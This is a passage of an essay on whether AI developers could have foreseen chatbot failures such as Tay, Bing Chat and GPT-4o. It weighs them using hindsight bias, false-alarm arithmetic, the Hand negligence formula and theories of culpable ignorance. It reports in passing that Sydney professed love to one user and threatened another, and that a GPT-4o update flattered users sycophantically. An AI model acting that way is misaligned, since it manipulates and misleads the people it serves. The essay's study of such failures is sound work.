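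The economist Thomas Schelling wrote of "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely" in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. The phrase fits Microsoft's preparations for Bing Chat fairly well, since its filters dealt mainly with hateful and criminal content.

The comparison with Pearl Harbor fails in one important way, because Microsoft could question its own chatbot for as long as it liked, while American analysts had no such access to the Japanese fleet. A developer who finds a signal ambiguous can run more conversations to see whether the behaviour recurs.

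Noise is one explanation for Pearl Harbor, but Northridge's CIA article on the attack, *Pearl Harbor*, emphasises national stereotypes and wishful thinking. Wishful thinking reflects worse on a developer than noise does, and it may fit GPT-4o better, because OpenAI had conflicting signals about the update and followed the one that allowed it to launch.

### GPT-2 and other warnings that missed

OpenAI had itself raised an alarm that turned out to be at least premature. On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications" and released a much smaller one.

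*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists fears of fake news articles, impersonation of people in emails, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps that year, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI at first simply held the full model back, and moved to a "staged release" only in May.

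In the meantime OpenAI monitored websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but most of them had little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no direct misuse in the forums it could read. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from less skilled people were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

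OpenAI's caution in staging the release may explain why the harm didn't happen, but only partly. A group of students at Brown University independently published a model similar to GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues report no wave of misuse from that either. Some people objected to OpenAI's caution at the time, including in a 2019 article in The Gradient titled *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*.

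OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could cause harm, not that it certainly would, so calling the warning false would be too simple. It admitted that governments and sophisticated criminals might be misusing the model undetected. It also expected that somebody would eventually offer the public a simple tool for generating text, which unskilled people could misuse, but said the timing was hard to predict.

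In 2019, OpenAI was largely right about the kinds of misuse to expect but wrong about which model would enable them and when. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded less foreign. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) also reports a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister and swindlers who posed as law firms.

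OpenAI also misjudged which kinds of misuse to prioritize. In March 2022 it wrote that the misuse it had encountered included racist role-play and spam for dubious medical products, both of which its first risk assessments had emphasized less than influence operations. Influence operations did follow, but according to The Decoder, OpenAI judged that one campaign, which promoted a German right-wing party, had limited reach overall. OpenAI can only judge the campaigns it catches, so this is weak evidence about propaganda in general.

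In the same GPT-2 report, Solaiman and colleagues used Tay as the standard example of harm by unskilled users, and wrote that future products would need "to be designed with malicious interaction in mind". This was sound advice, and Microsoft could have used it for Bing Chat. But in 2019 a reader could hardly have known that the passage on Tay would hold up better than the headline fear.

### What a warning is worth

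False alarms reduce the value of true ones. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an intelligence analyst who starts with a probability for each scenario, revises it with each signal, and has to decide when to alert someone.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Companies release 100 chatbots, of which 10 fail badly and 90 do no harm. Somebody publishes a warning before 9 of the 10 failures. The chance that a release will fail, given that somebody has warned about it, is

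P(failure | warning) = (a × p) / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

where p is the overall share of releases that fail (0.1), a is the share of failures that a warning preceded (0.9), and b is the share of harmless releases that a similar warning preceded. Everything depends on b.

| Harmless releases with a similar warning | Warnings in total | Warnings that a failure followed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 90 | 18 | 50% |
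| 45 of 90 | 54 | 17% |
| 81 of 90 | 90 | 10% |

In the last row the warning is worthless, because 10% of releases fail with or without one. But someone who studies only the ten failures will find a warning before nine of them in every row, and will think the warnings equally convincing in each. Tay, Bing Chat and GPT-4o are also a sample made up only of failures.

Nobody has counted b for real chatbots. It must be high for a general worry about offensive replies, as in the last row, and much lower for a warning about bots that republish strangers' words without a good filter. Jabberwacky and XiaoIce don't count as harmless releases of such bots, because both had filters. There may have been dozens of unfiltered bots that nobody bothered to attack, but few would have carried the name of a company as well known as Microsoft.

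False alarms are a more serious problem for Bing Chat. DeepMind's findings about hostile replies applied equally to ChatGPT, whose release had gone well. Gupta's complaint doesn't have this problem, because it was about Microsoft's own chatbot. The general warning about ratings and flattery had mostly come true before GPT-4o, since Sharma's team had found some sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. But sycophancy had rarely been bad enough for a developer to withdraw a model.

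### Cheap checks

A low probability of failure does not by itself excuse a developer. In 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand put the reason into a formula. A defendant who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the harm. If a $1,000 lock would prevent a $1 million theft, someone owes the precaution when the chance of theft is above 0.1%.

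Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply the formula fairly after an accident. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. Hiring an operator each winter would cost the city $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so the city ought to hire one if the yearly chance of a flood was over 10%. Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, and 24% of them chose to hire the operator. The rest heard it as a trial after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 57% held the city liable. The judge also warned about half of the students at the trial that hindsight is 20/20 and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made almost no difference.

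Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial may make people more inclined to blame than a hearing does, so hindsight may not explain the whole gap. But the result suggests that Microsoft and OpenAI would be judged more harshly by people who estimate the probability of harm after the event.

The formula needs a small change to fit a chatbot. The drawbridge operator would have removed the risk entirely, but a test catches only some faults, so P has to be how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

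Suppose, with invented figures, that a sycophancy test costs OpenAI $50,000 in staff and computing time, and that a week's delay costs another $150,000. A badly sycophantic update does $20 million of damage, counting harm to users as well as to the company, and the test catches 80% of such updates. The test is worth running if

$200,000 < 0.8 × P × $20 million

which means that P has to exceed 1.25%. If the test also held up one harmless update in 20 by mistake, at $1 million a time, the threshold would rise to about 1.6%. OpenAI was about to reward its model for thumbs-up ratings, its staff had been discussing sycophancy in that very model, and users were complaining about the previous version. It is hard to see how anyone could have put the chance of trouble below 2%.

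The objection about noise applies here too, because sycophancy was one danger among many. If OpenAI had needed a separate $50,000 test for each of the 21 risks in DeepMind's catalogue, the tests and one week's delay would have cost $1.2 million, and the combined chance of failure would have to exceed 7.5% to justify the expense. That is much less clearly worthwhile than a single test for sycophancy. But a developer doesn't have to treat all risks alike. OpenAI's change raised the risk of sycophancy in particular and had no obvious connection with other risks, such as leaks of private data.

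A limit on conversation length inconveniences users who want to keep talking. Microsoft later reported that about 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages. Suppose a loose cap would have cut off that 1% in a trial of a million conversations, each interruption was a $2 nuisance, and the cap would have halved the chance of a $10 million scandal. The interruptions would have cost $20,000, so the cap would have paid for itself if the chance of a scandal without the cap was above 0.4%. A strict cap that cut off one conversation in five would have cost $400,000, and on the same assumptions the chance would have had to be above 8%.

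The 50-message cap is easy to justify, unlike the five-turn cap, at least on what was known before anyone had used Sydney. If the 50 messages include the chatbot's own, that allows about 25 turns. The cap would have ended Roose's conversation well before Sydney said it loved him, but it would not have stopped Sydney from threatening von Hagen.

Hindsight is also less of a problem when a precaution is easy to take. In the 1975 experiments, knowing the outcome doubled the odds people gave it on average, and multiplied them by 3.5 at most. Someone who now thinks the chance of a flood in Duluth was 15% should therefore perhaps say 8%, which reverses the verdict because the threshold was 10%. For someone who thinks the GPT-4o update had a 20% chance of going badly wrong, even the largest correction would lower the estimate only to about 7%, and the sycophancy test would still have been worth running.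 The experiments, in which students read about the Gurkhas, may be a poor guide to how much a famous scandal distorts judgment, but the correction would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion about the test.

The formula can't determine whether OpenAI was right to launch after its testers objected. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, the assumption that anyone who causes an accident must have been careless. If users had liked the April update, hardly anyone would have criticised OpenAI for trusting an A/B test over its testers' vague impression. The company is easier to fault for not following up on that impression, since doing so would have taken little effort whether or not the testers were right.

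### Not knowing because nobody asked

Microsoft's managers may not have known about Gupta's complaint. Ignorance usually excuses people, but the philosopher Holly Smith examined exceptions in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one of her cases, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know of the danger, but would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal.

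Smith divides such cases into two acts. The doctor first fails to inform himself, which she calls the benighting act, and later does harm without realising it. When he treats the baby, he is doing what he thinks best, so it is unclear whether he is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the journal. On her analysis, he is to blame for the injury only if it was among the risks he knew he was running when he neglected the journal.

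For Bing Chat, the benighting act would be the failure to get complaints from India to the people building the product, and the unwitting act would be the launch. Anyone who runs a trial with real users knows that ignoring complaints means missing faults, so a hostile chatbot falls within the known risk. For Tay, the benighting act would be not finding out what had happened to other companies' Twitter bots. OpenAI's failure to build a sycophancy test is the clearest case, because its staff had already identified what they would miss without one.

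Gideon Rosen argued in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. They are to blame for their ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier wrong, such as failing to check. But they may not have realised that they ought to check, and then the same question arises about that ignorance. Blame must therefore trace back to an act that the person knew was wrong when they did it. Since we can rarely be confident that such an act occurred, Rosen concluded that we can rarely be confident in blaming anyone.

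By this standard, nobody outside Microsoft or OpenAI can say that a particular person was to blame. No public document shows that a manager thought a test was needed and decided not to run it. The closest case is OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers, but whoever made it may have believed the A/B results.

Many philosophers think Rosen requires too much for blame. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can also be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, arrogance or a lack of curiosity, if they could reasonably have been expected to do better. A surgeon isn't innocent just because it never occurred to him to wash his hands. This seems right, and negligence law doesn't require knowing wrongdoing either.

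Rosen's argument also concerns individuals, but a company can remain ignorant without any one person being at fault. Schelling wrote that surprise includes dangers "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of", in a passage that SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints. Gupta's complaint seems to have got lost in this way, somewhere between the support forum and the product team. It makes more sense to ask how the company handled complaints than to look for a guilty individual.

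### A public memory of failures

A shared record of past failures would make it easier for companies to check whether something similar had gone wrong before, and harder for them to plead ignorance. Sean McGregor, a machine learning engineer, helped create the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, he argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no collective memory, unlike aviation, which has long kept records of its accidents. Anyone could search the database. It already held more than 1,000 incident reports, mostly from the press, and Tay was among the first entries.

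The database came too late to help Tay's developers, but the developers of Bing Chat and GPT-4o could have used it. In Smith's terms, a developer that repeats a catalogued failure has skipped a search that would have taken an afternoon. It is hard to tell whether developers make such searches. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI mentioned the database in its postmortem, but this is weak evidence that they didn't search it, because companies seldom list what they read.

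Researchers had learned about Tay without it, but the lesson they drew was mostly about offensive language and hostile users. A catalogue of famous failures could also encourage the obsession with familiar dangers that Schelling described.

A list of failures also omits the number of similar releases that did no harm, which is the most important figure for the false-alarm calculation. A developer who searched for chatbots that learn from users would find Tay and Lee Luda but not the years when Jabberwacky ran without trouble. Such a list mostly omits near misses too. Pilots in the United States can report theirs confidentially to a system that NASA runs, so that others can learn from them. Before the launch, a catalogue built from news reports could not have included Gupta's quarrel with Sydney, because no journalist had heard of it yet.
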